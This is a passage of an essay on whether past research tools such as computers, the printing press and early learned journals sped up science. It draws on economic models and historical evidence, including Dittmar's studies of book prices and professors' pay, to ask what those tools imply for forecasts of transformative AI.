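# Scientific instruments and communication revolutions that accelerated discovery, and what they imply for AI

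## The argument from past research tools, and what counts as acceleration

Telescopes and microscopes extend the senses, printed books and journals carry results between researchers, and computers do calculations. Historians credit several such tools with great advances in knowledge, and economists have asked whether any of them sped up science as a whole. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. The question about past tools bears on forecasts of when it will arrive, called "AI timelines", because many of the shorter ones rest on the expectation that AI will speed up research, including AI research.

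Sceptics answer that the world has already tried this several times. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI brings transformative AI much nearer only if it speeds up research a great deal.
2. Researchers have already adopted powerful aids almost everywhere: computers, statistical software, the internet, search engines.
3. Research productivity, meaning the amount of scientific or technical progress per unit of research effort, did not visibly rise as they did so.
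4. So AI may fail to raise it too.

### Computers everywhere, and no visible speed-up

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) gives the clearest version of the third step, using economics as its example. Economists spend much of their time on regression, which means fitting statistical relationships to data. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take Jones a lifetime by hand, and a computer does it in a minute. Yet nobody thinks that the understanding of economies has improved on anything like that scale. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) makes the same point about work in general. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone must still decide which matrix to invert.

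Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* illustrates bottlenecks in research with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process saves at most the time that part took. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a biomedical project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by just under 5%, because grant decisions, mouse breeding and ethics approvals take as long as before.

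Benjamin Jones turns the idea into a formula. Research consists of many tasks, and the rate of progress is an average of the output at each of them. In Jones's main example the average is a harmonic mean, which weak tasks drag down heavily. Let machines account for a share *s* of research spending, and let them become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. The rate of progress then rises by the multiple

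η = [1 − s(1 − λ^(−1/2))]^(−2)

With *s* at one third, roughly the share of research spending that does not go on labour, a hundredfold improvement in the machines about doubles the rate of progress, and an infinite improvement multiplies it by 2.25. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, because centrifuges and particle accelerators cover the rest, the limit drops to 1.44. The limit rises if AI also does work that people now do. If infinitely capable AI took over all the machine tasks and a quarter of the human ones, progress could be up to 4 times as fast, and with 90% of the human ones, up to 225 times. Jones's threshold for transformative AI is a tenfold acceleration. To reach it in this example, AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks, however well it did the tasks it covered.

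How much to trust this model depends on whether the harmonic mean is the right assumption. Jones cites earlier estimates across hundreds of fields whose median is close to it, but those estimates drew on differences between people, not between machines. Jones also points to Amdahl's law, which has the same harmonic form, and to the many projects in which one failed step ruins the whole, though weaker bottlenecks would fit that second observation too. The remaining examples, including regression, are tools that vastly improved one task without making progress explode. The model is used to explain that missing speed-up, so these examples do little to confirm it.

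*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the standard source for the claim that the expected speed-up did not appear. It defines research productivity as growth divided by the effective number of researchers. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity halved about once a decade over some forty-odd years. Computers spread through every laboratory in these decades, yet research productivity fell in every area the paper studied, including farming, measured by crop yields, and medicine, measured by life expectancy.

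### The reply from counter-examples

The obvious reply is that the sceptics have picked the wrong tools. Computers and search engines mostly sped up what researchers were already doing, whereas some older tools showed things nobody had seen before. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who suspect in *Could AI slow science?* that AI may do science more harm than good, grant that better tools and accumulated knowledge can create new fields with easy discoveries to make. They count genetics and molecular biology among the new fields of the past century or so. The strongest examples for this reply are printing, learned journals, the telescope, the microscope, X-ray crystallography (which works out the arrangement of atoms in a crystal from how it scatters X-rays) and particle accelerators.

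Benjamin Jones cites telescopes and microscopes for the opposite conclusion. Jones argues that they improve on the human eye almost without limit, yet progress did not explode, so other bottlenecks must have held it back. The disagreement comes from the model's assumption that human researchers can do every task, at some cost, and that machines merely do some tasks better. That is true of regression but not of discovering the moons of Jupiter, which no number of people would have found with the naked eye.

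That suggests sorting tools into two kinds. A domain-opening tool yields observations or results that no amount of extra work with older tools could have yielded, while a work-speeding tool makes research that was already possible faster, cheaper or more reliable. A search engine is a work-speeding tool because, as Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* points out, a researcher finds online the same information that a library shelf held.

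Some cases are hard to classify. The test applies to results, and one instrument can produce both kinds. A telescope reveals new moons, and it also helps astronomers measure more exactly the positions of stars that everyone could already see. Jobs that would take very large amounts of labour are harder to classify. If one minute of computing replaces a lifetime of arithmetic, a job that keeps the same machine busy for a year replaces about half a million lifetimes. Clerks could do it in principle, but nobody would ever have begun, so the computer has effectively opened a new domain. The strict definition still counts such a job as speeding up existing work, so a tool described as "merely" faster may make possible work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

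The type of tool doesn't determine how much it accelerates science. A tool that only saves researchers time may contribute more than one that opens a new domain, if the time savings continue for centuries and the domain is small and soon exhausted.

### Three shapes of acceleration

"Science sped up" can mean that a field had a burst of discoveries and then returned to its earlier pace. It can also mean a lasting rise in the number of discoveries per year (the rate), or a rise in how fast that number grows (the growth rate).

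A field that makes 10 important findings a year will make 500 in 50 years. Suppose a new tool arrives at the start of that period. If it produces a single burst of 50 extra findings, the fifty-year total rises to 550. If it doubles the yearly rate, the total is 1,000. If it makes the yearly number grow by 3% a year, the total is about 1,130, and by the end the field is making over 40 findings a year. The table also gives the totals after ten years and after a hundred, assuming that the burst falls within the first decade.

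| | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tool | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Burst of 50 | 150 | 550 | 1,050 |
| Doubled rate | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3% yearly growth | 115 | 1,130 | 6,070 |

After a hundred years, the growing field is far ahead of all the others. After ten years, it has only 15 more findings than it would have had otherwise, which puts it behind both the field with the burst and the one with the doubled rate. If findings arrive at random, luck alone moves a ten-year total of 100 by about 10 in either direction. People at the time could therefore easily miss a rise in growth rate or mistake a burst for a revolution.

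The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. They separate innovations that raise productivity growth only while adoption spreads from "inventions in the method of invention", which lower the cost of research and so raise growth for much longer. They put microscopes and telescopes in the second group, think that the printing press acted as a catalyst to invention, and find suggestive evidence that generative AI belongs in the second group too.

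A rise in the growth rate matters most for AI timelines, although its advantage depends on how fast the growth is and how much research remains. Suppose transformative AI is 500 findings away. Reaching it would take 50 years at the old pace, 45 with the burst, 25 with the doubled rate, and about 31 with 3% growth, so over that distance a doubling beats slow compounding. But AI might bring about much faster compounding, because AI is itself a product of research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which systems able to do all of AI research build better systems, which do the research better still. If the loop made yearly findings grow by 30% instead of 3%, the 500 findings would take less than eleven years, which is faster than with either the burst or the doubling.

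Observers disagree about whether any such loop is starting. *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on a July 2025 expert workshop, says that some see the use of AI in AI research as the road to full automation, while others see it as a "mundane extension of existing software tools." Forethought notes the main objection, that physical work such as hardware development will hold the loop back. Chip design is a partial precedent, and the most likely earlier case of a research tool speeding up its own improvement, because engineers design chips on computers and each generation of chips helps to make the next. Chip density did keep doubling, but keeping up that pace came to require 18 times as many people, which counts against the expectation that the loop will run by itself.

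How much a tool accelerates research may depend largely on whether it keeps improving after researchers adopt it. Benjamin Jones expects a single jump in AI's abilities to raise economic growth more at first than later, since evidence suggests that progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Steady improvement could have a different effect. In a preliminary study, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the productivity of capital has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labour and everything else combined. They conclude that the main benefit of automation comes from giving tasks to machines that improve quickly, but they still expect the tasks that remain weak links to limit any explosion in growth.

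An acceleration can also be well worth having even if it falls far short of transformative. Benjamin Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year, the rate that has transformed living standards since 1870, with growth of 2.6%. Over 150 years, living standards multiply about 15 times at the lower rate and nearly 50 times at the higher one.

### Why the pace of science is hard to measure

All of this assumes that someone can count important findings. Papers are easier to count, but their number can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the yearly number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They give the example of plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move, which no number of papers written within the older geology would have produced. Paper counts can mislead about AI in the same way. Brand (2026),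 in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, finds that output per author has risen since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but mostly because teams have grown. If four people who would each have written one paper alone instead sign all four papers, each has four papers to their name, but science has gained nothing. Judging by their figures, tables and theorems, the papers don't seem to contain more results either.

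Measures of importance also have problems. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the vast growth in funding and staff. They also cite the share of prizes awarded for work published in the previous 20 years, which fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. That could mean fewer great discoveries or slower recognition of them. By a third measure, a paper is "disruptive" when later authors cite it without citing its predecessors. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, was not disruptive by this measure. Narayanan and Kapoor say that progress has clearly slowed relative to the effort put in, but that it is much less clear whether total progress has slowed.

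Even the figures of Bloom and colleagues depend on the choice of measure. They express chip progress in percentages, so every doubling counts the same. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. After twenty doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many transistors to the same area as the first did. If progress is measured in transistors added, a workforce 18 times larger is more than 50,000 times as productive per person. Percentages are the natural choice for studying economic growth, but the conclusion that "ideas are getting harder to find" rests partly on that choice.

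A before-and-after comparison also has to account for the earlier trend. A field that was already growing by 3% a year will make about twice as many findings in the 25 years after a tool appears as in the 25 years before, even if the tool contributes nothing. The comparison also has to cover enough time, because the lag between a tool's invention and the discoveries credited to it can be longer than a career. Baily and colleagues note that the basic inventions of modern computing were in place by the end of the 1940s and that the surge in economic productivity came some fifty years later. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Blekhman, the gains came once firms had reorganised their work around the machines. Reorganisation was the complement, meaning something else a tool needs before it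 produces gains, such as a theory, a technique, trained people or an institution.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody can observe the same decades without the tool. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the great innovations of the past 150 years may all have been needed just to keep the American economy growing at 2% a year. If so, the third step of the sceptical argument is weaker than it looks, because computers may have helped research greatly while problems got harder at the same pace. This is a fair point, but the same defence could be made for a useless tool. It also offers little support for short timelines, since AI that merely offsets the growing difficulty of research leaves the pace where it was. Baily and colleagues, who are optimistic about generative AI, similarly concede that it may have to match the contribution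 of earlier machine learning just to keep productivity growth at its recent level.

The closest substitute for the missing comparison is a natural experiment, a historical event that changed conditions for some researchers but not others, so we can compare the two groups. Such events are rare, and most claims about famous instruments rest on before-and-after stories.

Those stories come from a biased sample. The telescope and the microscope are famous because they worked, and historians have written little about instruments that looked as promising but led nowhere. Sceptics also choose their cases. They cite computers and the internet, which reached a science that was already large, well funded and crowded, where it would be harder for any single tool to raise total scientific output. A fairer test would start with every instrument that looked promising in its day and track what came of each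 one.

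## Printing: cheaper books and the rise of early modern science

Until the mid-fifteenth century, scribes copied nearly every book in Europe by hand, and the hundredth copy took as long as the first. Around 1450, Johannes Gutenberg of Mainz, Germany, began printing with movable type, which consists of separate metal letters that a printer arranges into a page, inks, presses onto as many sheets as the edition needs, and then reuses. Setting the type is slow, but the printer does it only once per edition. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, puts the average early edition at between 200 and 1,000 copies.

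Printing is mainly a tool for speeding up work, since enough scribes could have copied almost any text that came off a press. It is still a counter-example, because many historians think it played a large part in the scientific revolution, the transformation of astronomy, anatomy and other fields between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries. If they are right, printing greatly accelerated science without showing anyone anything new.

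### How much cheaper a book became

Writing out the text made up about two-thirds of the cost of a manuscript, according to the economist Jeremiah Dittmar's *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (2019). To track prices after Gutenberg, Dittmar collected more than 1,600 book prices recorded from 1460 to 1625. About half come from Christopher Columbus's son Hernando Colón, who bought books all over Europe and noted the price and place of each purchase. Relative to a labourer's wage, the price per page fell by 2.4% a year, partly because the kinds of book on sale changed. For books of similar format, material and subject, it fell by 1.7% a year.

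At 1.7% a year, book prices would fall elevenfold between 1460 and 1600, and at 2.4% they would fall thirtyfold. Dittmar also claims that a book often cost a year's wages in 1460 and less than a day's by the mid-1500s. With 250 working days in a year, as the paper assumes elsewhere, prices would have had to fall more than 250-fold in about ninety years, or 6% a year. At the measured rates, they would have fallen only five- to ninefold in that time.

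The rates are per page and the claim about wages is per book, but shorter books can't explain the whole gap, because the typical book would have had to become nearly thirty times shorter. A graph in the same paper, which holds length constant, shows the price of 200 pages falling from close to 100 days' wages in the 1460s to under one day's by 1600. That hundredfold fall is still over three times what the fitted trend implies. A few very expensive early books probably dominate the comparison of start and end points but have little effect on a trend fitted to all the sales. The elevenfold figure is the safest guide to how the price of a given kind of book changed.

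Older estimates for England and the Netherlands, cited in Dittmar (2011), *Information Technology and Economic Change*, suggest that prices fell by about two-thirds by 1500 and then much more slowly, with Dutch prices taking another three centuries to halve. In the newer data, prices kept falling at the same rate until at least 1618. The newer data look better because they record actual sales, whereas the Dutch prices are inferred from the cost of materials and labour. The English evidence is also thin, with only 32 prices from before 1450 (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in book production*).

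Competition partly explains why book prices fell steadily even though the basic technique of printing changed little between 1500 and 1800. Printing was a new trade outside the guilds, so anyone with the money could set up a press. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report on LSE's business blog that when one more printing firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25%.

### What cheap, identical copies made possible

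Eisenstein argues that printing changed scholarship in several ways. Most simply, more people could read a given book, and a scholar who once had to travel to a library could own a shelf of books by rival authorities. Printing also standardised books, so readers in different countries could have the same page, table or diagram in front of them, and when one found a mistake, the others knew exactly where to look. Printing mattered especially for pictures, because scribes who knew nothing about plants or anatomy easily spoiled detailed drawings, and hiring more scribes did not help. *Locating disease spread*, an article on medical images, dates modern scientific illustration from the printed books of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

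Printing also preserved texts. Manuscripts were lost when libraries burned or were dispersed, and scribes introduced new errors each time they copied one. A text printed in several hundred copies and spread across different cities was much harder to lose, and a printer could correct the errors of one edition in the next.

Printing helped science most by making it easier to compare texts. Eisenstein describes a scholar before printing who had a single hand-copied version of a work and no reliable guide to its author, title or date. Such a reader couldn't tell whether an odd number in a table was the author's mistake or a copyist's. With several books on the desk, scholars could easily see where authorities contradicted each other and whether an error came from copying or from the theory itself.

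Astronomy is the standard example. Ptolemy's *Almagest*, the second-century treatise that placed the Earth at the centre of the heavens, had existed in Latin since about 1175, but complete copies were scarce. A critical summary by the astronomers Peurbach and Regiomontanus was printed in Venice in 1496, and the full Latin text followed in 1515. Nicolaus Copernicus, born in 1473, belonged to the first generation of astronomers who could build a working library of such books. His *De revolutionibus* (1543), which set out a system with the Sun near the centre, relies heavily on earlier astronomers' observations. Readers could then compare the two systems. In 1563 the sixteen-year-old Tycho Brahe watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close together and checked the date against printed tables. The older tables, based on Ptolemy, were off by about a month, and the newer ones, based on Copernicus, by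 several days. Tycho concluded that astronomy needed far better observations and spent most of the next four decades making them.

The story fits Tycho better than Copernicus. Copernicus had sketched the Sun-centred system by 1514, a year before the full *Almagest* appeared in print, and circulated the sketch in manuscript. The summary of 1496 may well have helped him, but nobody can show that he would have failed without it. Eisenstein acknowledges this kind of difficulty. She writes that showing that printing made texts more uniform does not settle how uniform texts affected the way people thought.

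### Whether readers could trust a printed page

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian Adrian Johns attacked the argument that printing standardised texts, arguing that early printed books were often unreliable. Printers pirated one another's work, altered texts without asking the author, and corrected pages in the middle of a print run, so copies of one edition could differ. To decide which books to believe, readers relied on the reputation of the bookseller, the rules of the printers' guild and, later, learned societies. On this view, texts became reliable through people's long and considerable effort rather than through the press itself. Tycho ran a private press and a paper mill to keep control of his results.

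Evidence from the first decades of printing supports Johns. Dittmar quotes 1496 testimony to the Venetian authorities that rival firms stole proofs from a competitor's workmen and rushed the book out before the original printer could finish it.

Eisenstein replied to Johns in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, essentially arguing that early print should be compared with hand copying, not with modern publishing. In the first chapter of her own book, she had already warned against imagining early editions as uniform in the modern sense. She added that early print culture was "sufficiently uniform to permit us to measure its diversity", while nobody can say what an average edition was before Gutenberg. Printed lists of errors prove that the books contained mistakes, but they also let printers send the same correction to every owner of a text, which scribes had no way to do.

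Both positions can be true. The press produced near-identical copies almost immediately, but knowing which ones to believe took institutions, such as learned journals, that developed over the next two centuries. Printing needed these complementary institutions to produce its benefits, so their slow growth is one reason to expect a long lag.

### Professors' pay and the move towards science

Cheaper books would have done little for science unless people had an incentive to pursue it. Dittmar's 2019 paper examines one such incentive, professors' pay, using 8,357 annual salaries from the payrolls of seven Italian universities between 1400 and 1599. Before printing, the median professor earned about the same as a skilled building worker. Presses reached Rome in 1467 and Venice, Florence, Bologna and Padua by 1472. The median professor earned 1.4 times as much as a skilled worker in the last quarter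 of the fifteenth century, and twice as much by the second quarter of the sixteenth. Skilled workers' pay relative to labourers' hardly changed.

Professors of scientific subjects gained most. Their median pay rose from 1.2 to 2.5 times a skilled worker's, while other professors' rose from 0.9 to 1.5 times. Dittmar compares scientists and non-scientists at the same university in the same quarter-century, allowing for differences between faculties. The scientists' relative pay was about a quarter higher from 1475 onwards than in the 25 years before, with no clear sign that it was already rising. Before printing, humanists, who taught rhetoric, poetry and classical languages, had made the relative gains, but that trend weakened sharply afterwards.

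The scientific share of teaching also rose from the late 1400s, after slipping before printing, according to records of 29,016 lecture courses. When supply and price rise together, the usual explanation is that demand has grown. Among 21,586 graduates in German records, the chance of a scientific career, such as medicine or astronomy, also began to rise after printing and before the Protestant Reformation of 1517. But even at the peak, only about 1% of graduates had a recorded scientific career, and the records give careers for only a third of all graduates.

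Dittmar's explanation is that print made ability visible. Authors earned little from their books, because pirates took much of the market, but a book carried its author's name to distant universities and courts that were competing for talent. Print also rewarded being first. Galileo hurried the first telescopic discoveries into print in 1610 because he feared someone else would publish them. In the Italian data, a professor's pay rose by more than 60% after one more scientific or mathematical publication, while legal and medical books had no clear effect. The size of the effect is uncertain because most professors never published and the names in the payrolls are often ambiguous.

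A more basic weakness of the design is that all the university cities got printing within a few years of one another, which leaves no Italian universities without it to serve as a comparison group. The study is therefore a before-and-after comparison, although it is better than most because it compares scientists with their own colleagues.

The "science" category includes medicine and surgery, and the early gains seem to have gone mainly to physicians. Among professors in the arts faculties, where astronomers, mathematicians and natural philosophers taught, science pulled ahead only in the early 1500s. Dittmar argues that the European discovery of the Americas can't have caused the rise of science, which began before 1492. This argument holds for the overall figures but not for the astronomers and mathematicians, whose skills navigators needed.

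The 2019 paper is labelled "Version 0.1 – Preliminary", and LSE Research Online, the repository of Dittmar's university, lists no later version. CORDIS's *Information Technology and Institutions Supporting Human Capital Accumulation and Exchange*, the final report on the European grant that funded the research, repeats the main result for pay and teaching.

### Cities near Mainz as a natural experiment

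Dittmar's 2011 paper comes closer to having a proper comparison group. In the fifteenth century, the precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony needed to cast good metal type was a trade secret, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. The men who knew it had mostly trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had, and they opened print shops as they moved outwards. A city's distance from Mainz therefore affected its chance of getting an early press for reasons that had little to do with the city's own prospects.

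Cities that had a press by 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without one. When Dittmar uses only the differences in press adoption predicted by distance from Mainz, the estimated advantage rises to 78 points. The printing cities had not been growing significantly faster beforehand. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg does not predict a similar advantage, so the result is less likely to reflect a general benefit of being centrally located.

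This is good evidence that printing changed economic life, but it has little to do with science. The gains went overwhelmingly to port cities, and the estimated effect elsewhere is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dittmar credits merchants' manuals that taught arithmetic, bookkeeping and currency conversion, which were most useful where there was most trade. More important for the sceptical argument, economists had previously found no sign of printing's effect in economy-wide productivity, and several had concluded that the effect was tiny. Dittmar compares this to the long period when computers had no visible effect on productivity figures. A tool can evidently have a large effect in some places without a visible effect on aggregate statistics.

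Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2019), in *How the medium shapes the message*, apply the same method to famous people. They took nearly 40,000 people with biographies in at least 15 language editions of Wikipedia and counted how many were born in each period, relative to world population. The rate stayed flat for about 1,500 years, then rose by more than 50% around the time printing arrived. They found no such break among political and religious leaders, who had dominated the record before then. Cities that were more likely to adopt printing before 1500 because they were closer to Mainz also produced more famous scientists and artists. The estimated effect for political leaders was smaller and not statistically significant.

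The contrast with politicians is weaker than it sounds, because the margin of error on the estimate for politicians includes the figure for scientists. The comparison also doesn't adjust for city size. If printing made cities grow, as the 2011 paper found, more people of every kind would have been born in them, including famous scientists.

A deeper problem is that the study measures who is remembered. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues themselves conclude that each new medium tilts the historical record towards the kind of work it suits. An astronomer who wrote a fine treatise in 1400 may be missing from Wikipedia because the only copy rotted, while an equally good astronomer in 1550 may be included because 500 copies went on sale. Printing could therefore have produced the whole break by preserving names, even if it led to no additional discoveries. Salary records are largely free of this bias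 because payroll clerks wrote down what the university paid whether or not anyone remembered the professor. This is the main reason to give Dittmar's preliminary paper more weight than the study of fame.

### Universities, paper, humanism and rival courts

*On the Birth of Science as We Know It* (DeLong, 2026) lists printing as one of five forces that reinforced one another in the rise of early modern science. The others are rivalry among Europe's divided elites, a craft tradition of making instruments, a religious climate that often permitted the study of nature, and institutions that made it easier to reach stable beliefs.

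Several rival explanations fit the dates poorly. Universities, paper mills and the main translations of Greek science had all reached Europe by the thirteenth century, long before the changes in pay and teaching. Paper may have started the fall in book prices. AI Impacts cites a suggestion that it caused a drop in England around 1350, but the price data are too sparse to tell. Humanism was spreading at about the right time, but many humanists were hostile to medical and scientific research until at least 1450.

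Universities and royal courts existed too early to explain the rise of early modern science alone, but they could still have been a necessary complement to printing. Dittmar (2019) tested this across 2,202 European cities. Before 1450, cities with a university or a royal court were no more likely than others to have a scientist at work. From 1450 on, a university raised the chance in any half-century by about 18 percentage points and a court by about 15, compared with an average chance of 4% across all cities and periods. The simplest reading is that universities and courts already employed scholars, and printing gave them reasons to employ scientists.

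In East Asia, too, cheap copies were evidently not enough on their own to bring about a scientific revolution. Printing from carved wooden blocks was widespread there from the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907, but no revolution comparable to Europe's followed. The comparison is imperfect because block printing is a different technique from metal type, and the region differed from Europe in many other ways.

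Two further facts make it hard to give printing all the credit for what happened in Europe. Italy's population shrank in the first half of the fifteenth century and grew in the second, so some revival after 1450 was likely even without printing. And very little of what printers sold was science. In *Technology of cultural transmission I*, Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2022) object that theories about the spread of technical knowledge can't explain why so many early printed books were religious. Even in the late 1500s, scientific subjects made up only about 3% of titles. Science may have benefited partly by accident, because by 1472 Italian printers had produced more humanist books than they could sell, and competition pushed them to look for something new.

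### Ninety years to 1543, and the shape of the acceleration

Accounts of the scientific revolution often begin in 1543, when *De revolutionibus* appeared and Andreas Vesalius published an anatomy that listed errors in Galen, the ancient authority on the human body. That was a little over ninety years after the printing press. Part of the lag arose because prices fell gradually, printers worked through the backlog of ancient and medieval texts before turning to new ones, and scholars had to grow up with printed books before they could make full use of them. Vesalius had helped edit Galen for a Venetian printer shortly before publishing his corrections, so he knew in detail what needed correcting.

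The 90-year lag also depends on which event is counted. Copernicus held back his finished theory for decades, and using his manuscript sketch of 1514 instead would shorten the lag to about 65 years. Measured by the pay of science professors as a group, the lag was roughly 25 years. In 1500, there were few discoveries to suggest that a revolution was under way, but someone with access to the payrolls might have noticed that universities were paying more for science.

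Book output gives the clearest picture of growth over several centuries. AI Impacts uses historians' estimates of all the books made in western Europe, by hand or by press, and finds that the doubling time of production fell from 104 years to 43, or from about 0.7% growth a year to 1.6%. Over the three centuries to 1800, production would have multiplied by about 7 at the old rate and about 125 at the new one.

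The series is too coarse to date the change. Each figure counts books from the previous hundred years, with one figure per century up to 1500 and one per half-century after that. The figure for 1500 therefore covers fifty years of hand copying and fifty years of printing. The manuscript estimates also rest on many corrections for lost copies, and they show other large jumps in 900 and 1200, long before Gutenberg. The page's summary misdates the press to 1492, although its background section gives about 1439. This error does not affect the growth rates, because the calculation splits the series at 1500.

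To measure discoveries rather than books, Dittmar counts 1,323 major inventions and discoveries between 1200 and 1650 in a German reference work of 1908. The rate was low and level until 1450, and the number then grew steadily. Taken at face value, this is a rise in the growth rate, but the list has the same bias as the Wikipedia biographies, because a compiler in 1908 could include only what had survived.

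Professors' pay looks more like a step, rising for about fifty years and then levelling off at roughly twice its old value. The study of famous births also reports a step, but its method divides history into flat stretches, so it would show a step even if growth were steady.

Printing's effect on science is least likely to have been a temporary burst, because pay, book output and recorded discoveries all stayed well above their old levels for more than a century. There is reasonable evidence, mainly from the payrolls and course lists, for a lasting rise in the rate of scientific work. The evidence that growth itself sped up is strong for books but only suggestive for discoveries. Faster growth is also harder to attribute to printing in later years, because Galileo's generation had telescopes as well as books, and from 1665 researchers could read about one another's results in journals.

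## Learned journals: faster and more reliable exchange of results

Before 1665, a researcher in Paris could share a new result with people in London mainly by letter or in a book. A letter arrived within 8 to 12 days, but only the recipient and anyone they showed it to could read it. A book could reach hundreds of people, but few authors would write a whole book about one comet or one odd experiment. Learned journals, which print short reports of new work at regular intervals, could reach as many people as books and were almost as fast as letters.

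Letters between countries often passed through a few well-connected people. In London the best connected was Henry Oldenburg, the German-born and unpaid secretary of the Royal Society, a group of gentlemen who met every week to discuss and perform experiments. In 1664 Oldenburg tried to earn a living from this correspondence. He planned a handwritten newsletter of scientific and political news for wealthy clients at £8 to £10 a year (Moxham 2016, *Authors, Editors and Newsmongers*), but too few people wanted it.

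### Two periodicals in 1665

Denis de Sallo launched the first learned journal, the weekly *Journal des Sçavans* ("journal of the learned"), in Paris in January 1665 with the backing of Louis XIV's finance minister. It consisted mainly of accounts of new books in every field, and Moxham estimates that science rarely made up more than 40% of a year's content. The French had already asked Oldenburg to be their English correspondent. In March he launched his own periodical, the *Philosophical Transactions*, which was usually monthly and left out theology and law.

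*A History of Scientific Journals* (Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues, 2022) traces where each item in the 16-page first issue came from. After an introduction, Oldenburg printed ten items on subjects including Italian telescope lenses, the path of a comet, a deformed calf, whaling near Bermuda and clocks for finding longitude at sea. Seven came from abroad, including two that he took from the *Journal des Sçavans*. Only one, Robert Hooke's observation of a spot on Jupiter, originated in the Royal Society. Half the items named no source.

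News now travelled between the two capitals about as fast as the roads and the Channel allowed. Oldenburg's first issue included material from an issue of the Paris journal published three weeks earlier, and the Paris journal reviewed Oldenburg's issue two weeks later. A letter would have been just as quick, but the journals reached more readers.

It is uncertain how many people read the journal. The only surviving figure for a print run is 1,250 copies, from an agreement with an Oxford printer during the plague of 1665. The Royal Society had only about 150 fellows, so Oldenburg was hoping for a much wider readership. The printer had just broken even on one issue after selling 300 copies, less than a quarter of the run. A year's issues cost ten or eleven shillings, roughly a fifteenth to a twentieth of the price of the failed newsletter. But most of the text was in English, which few scholars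 on the Continent could read, and an authorised Latin edition appeared only in the 1670s.

Like printing, the journal was a work-speeding tool, since enough clerks could have sent the same news by post.

### Priority, and why it encourages disclosure

In 2015 the Royal Society's president, Paul Nurse, credited the *Philosophical Transactions* with establishing the four functions of a modern scientific journal: registering who made a discovery first, certifying that the work is sound, spreading it and archiving it.

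Registering priority could speed up science by giving researchers a reason to share their results. A discoverer may prefer secrecy, since rivals could use the result to make the next discovery or claim it as their own. But if credit goes to whoever reports a result first, waiting is riskier than publishing, and once the result is published, others can build on it. This works only if there is a dated public record that researchers trust.

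A dispute in 1669 shows how far the early journals provided one. Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch mathematician working in Paris, and Christopher Wren, the English architect and astronomer, had independently found very similar laws of motion. Oldenburg asked Huygens for his version but then printed Wren's without mentioning Huygens's. Huygens wrote to complain on 30 March. Oldenburg replied on 8 April, by the French calendar, that the Society had entered Huygens's contribution in its handwritten register, so nobody could suspect either man of plagiarism. He had assumed that Huygens would use the *Journal des Sçavans* if he wanted to publish.

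The dates in Fyfe and colleagues' notes show that the Paris journal published Huygens's account on 18 March, before either letter, so he cannot have been following this advice, although they write that he was. Oldenburg then reprinted the account in the *Transactions*. Officially, priority still depended on a manuscript book in London, but Huygens evidently thought that only print would secure his claim. This suggests that the incentive to publish already existed four years after the first issue.

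It did not work equally well for everyone. In the same year George Sinclair, a Scottish natural philosopher who had lost his university post, complained in print that the Society had failed to register his ideas. Oldenburg in turn accused him of plagiarising Robert Boyle, the Society's most eminent chemist. Fyfe and colleagues attribute the difference between Sinclair's treatment and Huygens's to social standing, since Huygens was the son of a powerful Dutch statesman. Hooke, by contrast, still wanted to keep some of his results secret, and complained that Oldenburg passed them on.

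### Checking by reply instead of by referee

The familiar story is weakest on certification. In 1665 the Society's council ordered that some of its members review each issue before licensing it, but Fyfe and colleagues found little sign that anyone did so. Some writers have taken this order as the origin of peer review, in which other experts assess a paper before publication. Fyfe and colleagues found only three clear cases of the Society intervening in what Oldenburg printed, and none was about whether a claim was true. The Society held back a report on an experimental ship until the king had seen the results, and it ordered a paper by the Duke of Norfolk, a benefactor, into print. In the third case, in February 1672, it delayed printing Hooke's reply to Isaac Newton's paper on light and colours because the fellows had applauded Newton's work only days earlier and so quick a refutation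 might look disrespectful.

Oldenburg also helped readers judge claims in other ways. He often named the people who had passed a report on to him. When a correspondent in Hamburg sent an unsupported theory of how pearls form, Oldenburg asked for the grounds and printed the answer. In the fourth issue he split up a pamphlet by the French astronomer Adrien Auzout and inserted Hooke's response to Auzout's criticisms at the relevant point. Readers could see the claim and the objection together, when they might otherwise have needed two publications from two countries. This probably made the exchange of results more reliable, though through public argument after publication rather than any check beforehand.

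The Society did not treat the journal as a place for established knowledge. It published many of its own experiments in books, and Fyfe and colleagues suggest that the fellows trusted what they had witnessed together more than the second-hand reports that filled Oldenburg's journal.

### A fragile start and a very long lag

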